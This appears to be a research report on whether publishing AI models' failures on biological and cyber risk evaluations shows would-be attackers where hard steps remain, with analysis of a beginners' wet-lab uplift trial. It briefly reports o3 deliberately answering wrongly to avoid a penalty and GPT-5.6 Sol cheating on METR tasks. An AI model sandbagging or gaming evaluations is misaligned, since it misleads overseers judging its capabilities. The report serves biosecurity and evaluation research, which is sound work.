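# Whether reporting what AI models fail at shows attackers where the hard steps remain

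## What the argument says and the terms it uses

Companies that build AI models, and government institutes that study them, test whether the models could help someone carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack. They publish many of the results, including some failures, in which the model could not do the task or people who used it did no better than people who didn't. A would-be attacker might learn from a published failure which part of his plan the model can't help him with, and therefore where he needs other help, even though most readers take the failure as good news.

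Suppose that causing some harm takes four steps, and an attacker has to complete all of them. A developer tests its model on each step and reports that the model failed step three and completed the others. A regulator who reads the report learns that the model cannot take anyone through all four steps. An attacker learns this too, and also learns that he can stop worrying about the other three steps and spend his money on step three, or look for a collaborator who can help with it.

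A *harm pathway* is the sequence of steps an attacker would have to complete to cause harm. Its *bottleneck*, or hard step, is the step whose difficulty most limits the attacker's chance of completing the pathway. A *failure result* is a published finding that a model, or a person using it, did not complete a tested step, or that the model gave the person no measurable help with it. A *success result* is the opposite finding.

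People who study these risks already think of them as pathways. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a typical "biorisk chain" that runs from bad intention through several stages of work to harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the pathway to a ladder. An attacker starts with some rungs (money, training, equipment), an AI model adds others, and the attacker can't cause the harm without the rungs still missing. In the four-step case, one rung is missing and has been identified.

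### What evaluators test, and who publishes the results

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model has abilities that could cause serious harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these evaluations from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. A model can fail a dangerous capability evaluation and still behave badly, or pass one and obey a malicious user.

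The cheapest form of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions that evaluators put to the model. They grade the answers against a key and report the percentage correct. The second form is the agent task, in which evaluators give the model tools and an environment, such as a simulated computer network, and score how far it gets towards a goal. The third is a trial with human participants. Some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it with ordinary resources such as internet search, and the difference between the groups' results is the model's *uplift*. An early example, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, reports a study of 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates, that measured how much a model helped people who already had internet access. Evaluators also use red-teaming, in which experts try to get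 dangerous help from a model in whatever ways they choose.

An attacker could learn more from some of these forms than from others. A benchmark often yields one aggregate score, and a score of 75% does not show which steps on a pathway are hard. Agent tasks and laboratory trials tend to come in stages, so they produce *step-level results*, a separate score for each step or task.

Developers publish test results mostly in model reports, also called system cards, which are released with new models. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, note that several leading companies and government AI institutes regularly publish results on such benchmarks. The public reports leave out many details that, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers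 already share privately with outside bodies such as national safety institutes. Epoch AI, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, calls the methods and results of most biology tests "often very opaque" and suspects that fear of helping attackers explains only part of this.

This system includes failure results by design. A developer often wants to make an *inability claim*, which says that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability, and failures are the evidence for it. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state whether a given score would be strong evidence that a model lacks the capability. In their sample text, an imaginary developer declares in advance that a score below 60% would count as such evidence. Another sample passage, also with invented figures, breaks down human experts' scores by subject and names the subject on which one group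 of them did worse. The drafters consulted biosecurity experts and changed or removed criteria that the experts flagged as sensitive, but they kept this sort of breakdown.

### Information hazards and attention hazards

The vocabulary for this debate comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Bostrom leaves aside false information, which can also do damage.

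He then sorts hazards by what one person passes to another. A *data hazard* comes from specifics, such as a blueprint. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop without the specifics. An *attention hazard* arises when "the mere drawing of attention to some particularly potent or relevant ideas or data" raises the risk, even if those ideas or data are already public.

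Bostrom argues that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary "faces a vast search task" in finding the one most likely to work for him. Anyone who points out the few promising ones shortens that search. Defenders do this by accident whenever they concentrate their public discussion on one class of threat, and the better they are at identifying their own worst vulnerabilities, the more their conclusions help an adversary.

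A failure result fits this last category best. It is not a data hazard, because nobody can learn how to do step three from reading that a model could not do it. It is not much of an idea hazard either, because the attacker in the example already has his pathway. *Bioinfohazards* (Crawford, Adamson and Ladish), a guide to what people should and should not share about biological risks, similarly distinguishes giving a bad actor a new idea from giving him the details for carrying one out. A failure result does neither, and only shows which piece is missing. A report that also explained what would have fixed the failure would be different and worse, but the argument does not depend on such a report.

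Bostrom's idea fits this case imperfectly, for two reasons. First, he has in mind an adversary choosing among countless ways to do harm, whereas the reader of a failure result has already chosen one and is looking for its weak point. Searching four steps is a much smaller task, so help with it is less useful. Second, a test may establish something new. Perhaps nobody knew that this model failed at step three until the developer ran the test. An attacker with access to the model could often find that out by trying, though it would take some time. He could not so easily repeat a long trial with many human participants, and to that extent the published result gives him a fact he would not otherwise have had.

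### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument against publishing failures needs all of the following:

1. A reported failure locates a step that is still hard.
2. The attacker did not already know this.
3. Knowing it changes where he spends his effort.
4. He can get other help with that step.
5. The added risk outweighs what publication gives everyone else.

The first four premises imply only that publication adds some risk. The fifth turns that risk into a reason to withhold. Nobody has put credible numbers on any of the five, but the argument's structure alone is a reason for caution, because the first four must all hold. A reader who gave each of those four even odds, assuming the ones before it held, would put the chance of all four holding for a given attacker at about 6%. That might still be too high if the harm were large enough, so the fifth premise needs to be examined before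 it is accepted or rejected.

A low score is not enough to satisfy Premise 1. The result must be specific to a step, and the model must have failed because of the step itself rather than a defect in the test. Evaluation designers are under pressure to produce such results. CSIS wants evaluators to measure which bottleneck a model weakens and which physical constraints remain. In *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, SecureBio, which works on such tests, lists "infohazard tradeoffs" among the difficulties of the work, because a highly valid test should be specific to a harm. If that is right, better tests will make failures more informative.

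Whether premises 2 and 3 are true depends on the attacker. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a commentary on one trial with human participants, argues that the worrying cases are people with some expertise who are held back by particular gaps in knowledge, equipment or procedure. Premise 3 is more likely to be true of such a person, because he has effort to redirect. But he usually knows where he is stuck, so premise 2 is less likely to be true of him. A complete beginner, by contrast, may well learn something from the report but may be able to do very little with it.

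Premise 4 is easy to overlook. If the attacker can't get help with step three from anyone or anything, he learns from the report that his plan will fail, and he may give up. Shevlane and colleagues provide the best support for the premise when they remark in passing, about models in general, that the user can sometimes supply a missing capability himself or get it from other people or other AI systems. So a model's weakness at one step doesn't guarantee that the attacker will fail there. How often such help is available will depend on the step.

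Premise 5 requires a comparison with the benefits of publishing, which are considerable. As McCaslin and colleagues argue, published results let governments and outside experts avoid both too much caution and too little. Publication also gives them time to prepare safeguards before a capability arrives, and lets outsiders check the developer's work. Crawford and colleagues add that secrecy does harm, because researchers who never hear of a danger cannot build defences against it and may run into it by accident.

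### Who has made the argument

No author appears to have stated all five premises together, so this report has to assemble the argument from general warnings about publishing evaluation results. Most of those warnings are not about failures.

The fullest discussion is in Shevlane and colleagues, who list four kinds of material that evaluators should be careful about sharing: evaluation results, datasets used to test for dangerous capabilities, techniques that draw out those capabilities, and models trained to be dangerous for research. They reason that an evaluation could demonstrate a new offensive technology, and that news of it could spur investment in weapons programmes or cyber operations. They compare this to the nuclear bomb, since people have said that the most valuable secret about it in the 1940s was that it was possible. This warning is about results that show a model succeeding,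 and nothing in it suggests that reporting failures would have the same effect. The same paper recommends that developers consider ways of reporting their results to outsiders.

Under one proposal in the paper, developers might tell one another only when a model had passed a high threshold of dangerous capability, and share more at release. Many failures would then go unreported for a while, but the motive is commercial. Detailed scores could reveal a coming product to competitors and tempt them to rush their own.

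Later warnings are broader and less specific about the mechanism. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, sorts findings into public, restricted and private tiers in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* because reports may raise awareness of how someone could misuse AI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) singles out methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities as potentially sensitive. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses how outside assessors might disclose their findings, lists a lower risk of exposing vulnerabilities as one advantage of publishing nothing.

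In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), Lewis, Millett and colleagues hold that the information that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous. Their warning is about revealing the information itself, not just saying which information is hard to discover. McCaslin and colleagues also warn about supplying what an attacker lacks, and their examples of hazardous disclosure include detailed information about how to carry out critical parts of an attack.

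We should not read too much into the absence of a full statement, since someone who believed the argument might think it unwise to explain it in public. Crawford and colleagues complain of this habit in biosecurity, where calling something an "info hazard" ends the conversation and nobody may ask for the reasons. Still, because nobody has written the argument out in full, nobody has had to defend it, and some of its adherents are more confident than the scrutiny of its premises justifies.

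### Two replies

One reply is that premise 2 is false because attackers already know the hard steps or could look them up. Public bodies have studied the matter. *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* describes a framework that the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, developed at the request of the Department of Defense and other agencies. One of its uses is to identify bottlenecks and barriers. Bostrom would answer that public ideas can still become more salient when people keep discussing them, so the reply requires both that the information be public and that attackers have noticed it.

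The other reply is that publishing successes is more dangerous than publishing failures. People who give this reply don't dispute the first four premises, but they hold that an evaluator who publishes successes and withholds failures is withholding the less dangerous results. The four-step case gives this reply some initial support, because the attacker learned from both kinds of result. If the developer had reported only the failure at step three, the attacker would not have known that the model could do the other steps.

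## What a failed test does and does not show

In the four-step case, the developer reported that its model failed step three, and the attacker concluded that step three is hard. That inference is premise 1, and the report alone doesn't justify it. A model can fail a test of step three for any of these reasons:

- It lacks the ability.
- It refused to do the task.
- The evaluators' *elicitation* was weak: their prompts, tools and effort did not bring out the best performance the model could give.
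- The tools broke, or the *harness* did, which is the software that runs the test, connects the model to its tools and collects its answers.
- The grader marked a correct answer wrong.
- In a trial with people, the participants used the model badly.
- The evaluators made too few attempts, or recruited too few people, to detect an effect.

A failure shows that step three is hard for the model only if the model lacked the ability to do it, and even then only for that model on that date. A newer model can score much higher within months. In April 2026, SecureBio tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and one scored 53.2% on a test of rare specialist knowledge in biology. OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in late June, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says it scored 68% on the same test.

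### Weak elicitation, small samples and struggling participants

Elicitation can greatly change a test result. Stein-Perlman (2025) gives several examples in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, and admits to cherry-picking them. Meta tested a model's cyber abilities with very little elicitation, and when other researchers redid one set of tests on the same model with more care, the score rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then allowed the same model several attempts at each task and got about 0.72.

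A model may also fail on purpose. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that a good physics score would bring a penalty, so it should answer wrongly. The paper also cites work on cyber agents whose performance kept rising as evaluators let them generate more text, over several orders of magnitude. An agent that fails with a low limit on text might pass with a limit ten times higher.

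A score sometimes depends on which attempts the evaluators count as failures. The research organisation METR (2026) estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks. When METR counted those attempts as failures, the estimate was about 11 hours, and when it counted them as successes, the estimate was more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a very wide margin of error. METR regards the whole measurement as especially uncertain.

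A model can also fail a test because the sample is small. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of three biology tasks for AI agents, ran each model ten times on each task. Ten runs are enough to spot a model that nearly always succeeds. But a model that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts has about a 6% chance of failing all ten, and someone who can keep trying wouldn't be much hindered by that success rate.

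Trials with people need many participants to detect a real effect. Suppose 100 people attempt a step, half of them with a model's help, and the model doubles the success rate from 10% to 20%. Fewer than a third of such trials would find a statistically significant difference. The rest would find no significant uplift, which a careless reader would take to mean no uplift.

A trial also measures the person and the model together. If novices in a laboratory trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran do no better with a model, the model may have had nothing useful to offer, or the novices may have asked it the wrong questions or ignored its good answers. The test format can also hamper people. Liu and colleagues suspect that they underestimated their human experts, who worked without AI, because the benchmark asked biologists to write code for problems they would normally solve with dedicated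 software or by hand.

### Refusals and tool errors in the GPT-5.5 assessment

SecureBio's April assessment shows how refusals affect a score. OpenAI gave SecureBio about a week of access to two *checkpoints* (saved versions of a model) and switched off the content filters that normally screen biological requests. The checkpoints could still refuse, because developers also train models to decline some requests.

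Refusals hardly affected the later checkpoint's scores on the four question-and-answer tests. It refused no questions on two of them, 0.1% on another and 4.9% on the last, so its raw scores come close to measuring what it knows. Other models refused far more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions on one test but still outscored the checkpoint on the questions it did answer.

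The checkpoint refused more often on agent tasks, declining 23% of the attempts at one of ABC-Bench's three tasks, wholly or in part. SecureBio therefore gives two scores for each task. The raw score counts a refusal as zero, while the refusal-corrected score averages only the attempts that weren't refused. A model that refuses 23% of attempts and averages 60% on the others gets a raw score of about 46%, so a reader who sees only the raw score will underestimate the model's ability.

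The corrected score depends on the assumption that the refused attempts would have gone about as well as the others. When a model refuses nine questions in ten, its corrected score covers only the few it answered, which may be unusual. Liu and colleagues also leave refusals out, and several of the models they tested refused every attempt at one task, so those models have no score for it.

Both the raw and corrected scores had problems on SecureBio's other agent benchmark, a workflow of nine tasks. The checkpoint refused often on most of them, and on one task every run contained a refusal, which left no runs to average for the corrected score. Sometimes the checkpoint refused but then kept working and gave an answer that earned credit, which the raw score included and the corrected score left out. SecureBio found it difficult to draw conclusions from the few runs without a refusal, which seems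 right.

A refusal makes a step hard for an attacker using that model, but it doesn't show that the step is hard in itself. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the version with safeguards refused one task outright, while a test version without trained refusals set the highest score yet on it. The refusal showed where a safeguard was, and an attacker might learn from a pattern of refusals which tasks the developer thinks dangerous. That may be useful to him, but it doesn't tell him which tasks are difficult.

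Refusals can be hard to recognise. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) cites an audit in which researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute searched 6,390 transcripts, the full records of what models did during tests. One model had refused about 30% of its tasks by typing the refusal into the tool for submitting answers. A scoring program that checks only the submission would record each of these refusals as a wrong answer.

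Models can also lose points for minor errors in using tools. SecureBio's reviewers read the checkpoint's transcripts on ABC-Bench and found strong biological reasoning alongside simple slips, such as wrong indentation in a Python script. Python uses indentation to mark the structure of a program, so a few misplaced spaces can stop a script from running. Liu and colleagues considered this kind of slip trivial enough to correct in the human experts' submissions before scoring them.

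They also ran one of the tasks in a real laboratory, with an older OpenAI model writing the scripts. When a script failed to run, a human assistant passed the error message back, and the model consistently fixed the problem in one round. All three experiments succeeded, a better record than the model had in simulation, where Liu and colleagues suspect it had not always checked its own work. Three experiments are very few, but the simulation score evidently understated what the model could do with a little ordinary help.

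### When the grader is wrong

The best-documented case of faulty grading comes from software engineering. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems, and a model passes one if its code passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove unfair ones.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the dataset. OpenAI took 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required specific implementation details, so correct solutions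 failed. For example, one test required a function name that the problem never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

That comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, when the best model was failing about 19%. Bad tests could therefore explain most of the failures that seemed to show the limit of the models' ability. They may not explain all of them, since models sometimes passed flawed problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had thought almost impossible, in at least one case apparently by using memorized release notes for the software.

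OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation.

We can't assume the same rates for tests of dangerous capabilities, because the tasks differ and the graders often do too. But developers keep many biology tests private, so outsiders can't inspect them as they could SWE-bench Verified. The last few failures of a strong model are also generally less trustworthy, because as models improve, they solve more of the fair problems but still fail the impossible ones, so a growing share of their failures are false. Milder defects may have a different effect. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) describes a model that made a correct diagnosis but lost the marks because it hadn't used the section headings the grader checked for,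 and suggests that stronger models are the most likely to recover from this sort of mismatch.

### How much detail the reader gets

How much the evaluator publishes about a failure also affects what an attacker can learn from it. Suppose an evaluator tests three models on the four steps, with 100 attempts at each. The percentages below are invented.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
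| Model A, raw score | 95 | 90 | 20 | 75 |
| Model A, after diagnosis | 95 | 90 | 80 | 75 |
| Model B, raw score | 90 | 85 | 85 | 40 |
| Model C, raw score | 85 | 90 | 75 | 35 |

Model A's aggregate score would be 70%, which would hide its 20% score at step three. According to its published principles, SecureBio reports overall summary statistics so that developers can't identify particular tasks and train for them. This also hides which steps a model fails. Its report on GPT-5.5, however, breaks the agent benchmarks down by task. Some public statements give even less detail than an aggregate score. Stein-Perlman quotes DeepMind's explanation of why Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities: "it does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages." An attacker would already know that such stages exist, and the statement doesn't identify them.

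In this example, step-level scores direct the attacker to step three, which is the wrong step. The argument against publishing failures is about scores at this level of detail.

The evaluator reads the transcripts and finds that the attacker was wrong about step three. Of model A's 80 failures there, 60 were refusals and 12 were correct answers that the grader rejected. Without the refusals, 40 attempts remain, and 32 of them were right, counting the 20 that passed and the 12 that were misgraded. Model A's corrected score at step three is 80%, which makes step four its weakest.

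Evaluators can't always do this work by hand. Mohl and colleagues note that a single agent task can consume between 100 million and a billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), far too many for people to read through. They built automated scanners that found real faults in five widely used benchmarks, though the scanners missed some cases and worked much better on some benchmarks than on others. Model reports seldom give readers enough information to make the diagnosis themselves. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared three companies' reports with the STREAM standard and found that none described its elicitation in full.

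Comparing several models helps show whether a step is hard in general or only for one model. Models B and C do well at step three, so even without a diagnosis the attacker could have guessed that the problem there was specific to model A. After model A's score is corrected, all three do comparatively badly at step four, which is much better evidence of a hard step than any single failure. SecureBio's public dashboard covers models from nine companies over more than three years, although it mostly compares scores on whole tests.

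Comparisons between models can also mislead. On one virology test, OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to pick a single correct answer. When SecureBio required them to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had hidden a real difference between them. Evaluators should also suspect the test when every model fails a step. OpenAI chose its 138 problems because a strong model kept failing them, and most of the problems were flawed.

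Liu and colleagues recommend that benchmark tasks correspond to individual steps on a pathway to harm, because this makes the results more informative. They acknowledge that publishing such results carries an attention hazard. They judged that the benefits outweighed this risk and published the scores for all three tasks, but withheld the prompt for one.

### Why the lowest score need not be the bottleneck

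Even if a proper evaluation correctly finds that models do worst at step four, that step may not be the bottleneck for an attacker. His chance of completing the pathway is the product of his chances at each step, given that he has completed the earlier ones. Those chances depend only partly on how well a model does, because he may also have other help.

A step that a model fails may be easy for people. Kirgis and colleagues mention CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. These hold back AI agents on tests of web browsing even as the agents improve at everything else, yet most people solve them in seconds. If a model completes a step 35% of the time and an ordinary person completes it 95% of the time, the attacker will do it himself.

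A model can be a considerable help even on the step where it scores lowest. In the ABC-Bench results, every model with a score on a task beat the median human expert, including on the task where models did worst.

An attacker may not need the step that a model failed. The test designer has one version of the pathway in mind, and if another version reaches the same end without that step, being unable to do it won't stop the attacker.

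Scores for different steps may not be comparable. Liu and colleagues give partial credit, so an average of 0.4 could mean that four attempts in ten succeeded completely, or that every attempt met 40% of the criteria and none would have worked. Their tasks also leave out some steps of the pathway, and an agent can do most of what they test by writing code. The bottleneck may be a step that no computer-based benchmark includes, in which case the lowest published score is only the lowest among the steps that were convenient to test.

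### Who is misled

Together, these problems make premise 1 weaker than it looks. A report that says only that a model failed a step is weak evidence that the step is hard, and even weaker evidence that it is the bottleneck. An attacker who relied on such a report might spend money on a step the model could have done for him.

Unfortunately, the public also reads these reports of failure. If the model failed because it refused or because the test harness broke, a developer who cites the failure as evidence of inability is reassuring people about an ability the model may have. OpenAI makes this point about its own work when it warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments developers give for thinking a model safe. For example, according to Stein-Perlman, Meta's tests gave it no good reason to think its low-scoring model lacked dangerous cyber capabilities, although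 this turned out to be true.

Evaluators can prevent false reassurance by diagnosing failures better, and a well-diagnosed failure is also the kind that satisfies premise 1. I doubt that leaving failures vague to keep attackers guessing is worth the false reassurance it causes. An attacker with access to the model can correct his mistake by trying the task, but members of the public can't run the test themselves and will usually believe the report until another evaluator repeats the work.

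## Failures reported from biology tests

The most thorough failure result in biology comes from a trial in a working laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 beginners spent eight weeks on practical tasks, half of them with AI models and half with only the internet. The models made no significant difference to the main outcome. Few published failures are studied as carefully or described in as much detail, so this one is a good test of what an attacker could learn.

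### The trial and its results

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do in biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to the internet group and 77 to the model group, which also had the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off.

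Each person had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours. The five tasks together modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate so that together they produced nothing dangerous. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to work out a procedure, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and try again when they failed. To keep participants working alone, the researchers blocked email and messaging and let them read online forums but not post on them. The scientists who scored the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

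Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence, and the main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing all three. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference of one person is too small to support any conclusion, since two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%.

Completion rates varied widely between tasks. The model group did better on four of the five, but none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the model group did significantly better on one task. In the full sample, it finished that task about six days sooner on average. But Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks at once, and chance alone would produce a success-rate difference that strong on at least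 one of five tasks about one time in ten.

The trial turned out to be too small for the outcome it measured. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and 150 people would have been enough to tell those apart. At the much lower rates they observed, they calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of a beginner's odds. They could easily have missed a modest benefit at each task. If a model raised the chance of success by a fifth at each of the three core tasks, the chance of completing all three would rise by about 73%, from 6.6% to 11.4%, and a trial of this size would usually fail to detect that increase.

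Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical analysis. They estimate that access to AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% chance of being in that range if the assumptions of the analysis hold. The true effect could therefore be anything from a moderate hindrance to a large help, although they put the chance of some benefit at about 85%. They chose this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

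The evidence on partial progress is consistent with this. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into smaller steps and counted how many people got past each one. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, and the estimated probability that models helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96% across the tasks. The count of 21 is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so an early lead shows up again at each later step. The model group led on all four tasks, but the same people attempted them all, so some of the lead could exist because the people in that group were slightly more capable.

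So the trial produced a failure result for the whole sequence and, for the individual steps, an uncertain hint of success.

### What forecasters had expected

Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Thirty were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core sequence. The virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. The superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, but even they greatly overestimated how much the models would help.

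Even virologists, who know the laboratory work well, couldn't predict how a beginner with an AI model would do, so a would-be attacker probably couldn't either. This supports premise 2, that the attacker did not already know the result.

The well-established surprise is how seldom beginners succeed at all, with or without a model. The trial rules out a success rate anywhere near 27% in the model group. Models could still roughly double the success rate, as the forecasters expected, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

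About 94% of the participants failed to complete a simplified version of the work, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory, free materials and, in the model group, models without their usual filters. This is discouraging for an attacker who is also a beginner. The figure covers the whole core sequence, so he can't use it to decide which step to spend his money on.

The forecasters found the result mildly reassuring. Parry and colleagues had also asked them how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together. The median was higher, at 0.7%, when they were asked to imagine a hypothetical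 later trial in which 25% of the model group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. The shift after the real results was small, but it counts on the benefit side of premise 5 because a published failure changed the judgement of people who study the risk.

### How people have read the null result

Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase beginners' completion of complex laboratory work but did provide a modest benefit. In its own summary, Active Site is somewhat confident that there was no large effect and says that measuring a small one would take a larger sample. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) counts the trial among the two most rigorous attempts so far to ground the debate about AI and biosecurity in evidence. The other is *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, in which Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested beginners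 on computer-based tasks.

In a post for METR, Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, gives his personal view that the trial suggests the current risk is lower than most experts had inferred from benchmark scores. He also warns that trials like this may underestimate what models can do elsewhere, because many people are slow to learn how to use a model well. The participants' behaviour gives this warning some support, since some barely used the models while others generated as many as 1.4 million tokens. But the heavier users did no better on the one task where Hong and colleagues checked. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models lowered their opinion of how much the models helped, while those without came to believe they were missing out on more help.

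Critics object that the trial tested beginners rather than people with some training, who ask better questions and notice wrong answers. Hong and colleagues partly agree, noting that beginners may not recognise an incorrect answer or know what to ask next. If the critics are right, models could be giving experts real help well before any trial with beginners detects an effect. Righetti also wants studies of experts, but expects them to be much harder to run. The usual reply to the critics is that beginners vastly outnumber experts, so a small improvement in a beginner's chances could still matter a great deal.

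Another objection is that participants had 156 hours, while an attacker could spend years on the work. Active Site says the short timeframe is one likely reason so few people in either group succeeded, and Hong and colleagues suggest longer studies. The model group was further along when the eight weeks ended, so with more time it might have completed more tasks than the internet group. The internet group might equally have caught up, and the trial can't show which would have happened.

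The models were also old by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. Participants mostly used models released in the first half of 2025, and had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Righetti notes that companies launched four new frontier models during the trial. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. The forecasters, however, expected newer models to change little. Once they knew the 2025 results, their median prediction for the model group was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

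All these objections make the trial less reassuring, but most also make it less useful to an attacker. For example, someone with a doctorate in biology learns little about their own weak points from undergraduates' results. Similarly, a 2025 model's failures are a poor guide for anyone planning to use a 2026 model.

### What an attacker could learn from the trial

An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the paper and authorised its release. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board. One of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, whose reporting tiers would keep some findings private. The paper gives the decision one sentence and doesn't include the board's reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone raised the concern about revealing hard steps to attackers.

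Hong and colleagues' paper contains a lot of step-level detail, with a completion rate for every task in both groups and a chart of how many people dropped out at each smaller step. Active Site repeats the task completion rates in its summary for general readers. The paper links to the registration, the analysis plan and the code. Its list of public material does not include the participants' conversations with the models, which would show where each person got stuck and what the model told them.

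The internet group's figures are the most likely to interest an attacker, because they show how often beginners complete each task without any AI model. These baselines surprised Hong and colleagues, since beginners did much worse than expected on some tasks and much better on another. According to Righetti, researchers had disagreed sharply about what beginners could do, and the trial that supplied an answer cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. An attacker could hardly have produced these figures himself, so premise 2 has real support here.

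But the researchers would have reported these baselines even if the models had tripled participants' success rate, because any trial of this kind needs a comparison group. A rule against publishing model failures would have kept the baselines from an attacker only if it also covered the results of people who worked without a model.

The comparison between the groups is much less informative about hard steps, because the range of plausible effects for each task includes both no help and substantial help. From the transcripts, Hong and colleagues report that models gave usable step-by-step instructions for one task and frequently gave wrong answers on another. This failure is the closest thing in the paper to what the argument describes, because it is explained and tied to a specific task. A beginner might not have noticed that the answers were wrong, so a warning about them could have helped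 him while those models were the best available.

An attacker also can't reliably rank the tasks by difficulty from their completion rates. Participants chose what to work on, some tasks opened only after others, and the researchers released tasks at different points in the eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn that they can't cleanly separate the effect of a task's difficulty from these other influences. They also simplified some tasks and left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so the trial may have missed the bottleneck a real attacker would face.

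The shorter publications about the trial give an attacker much less information. Parry and colleagues report success rates only for the whole core sequence, and Righetti's post mentions signs that models helped at individual steps but doesn't name them. A policymaker could get the main lesson from either publication without seeing any step-level results.

Some of the limits on the trial's value to an attacker may not last. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year, with methods transparent enough for policymakers to interpret the results. That would clearly help anyone trying to judge the risk, but it would also make step-level failures public while the tested models were still in use. The researchers would then need a better explanation of what they publish and why than one sentence about an advisory board.

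### How one reported weakness aged

Some of the models that helped beginners so little in the laboratory had already outscored most virologists on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 322 questions about practical virology, with a focus on troubleshooting experiments, and leaves out overtly hazardous material. o1 and o3 tied on this test when it was given in an easier format.

When the test came out in April 2025, TIME reported that virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields, while o3 scored 43.8%. In a post for METR, Righetti wrote that o3 outscored 94% of the experts. TakeOverBench's page *Biological weapons development* tracks scores on the test for models released before and after o3.

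| Who took the test | Model's release or test date | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own fields | – | 22.1% | TIME |
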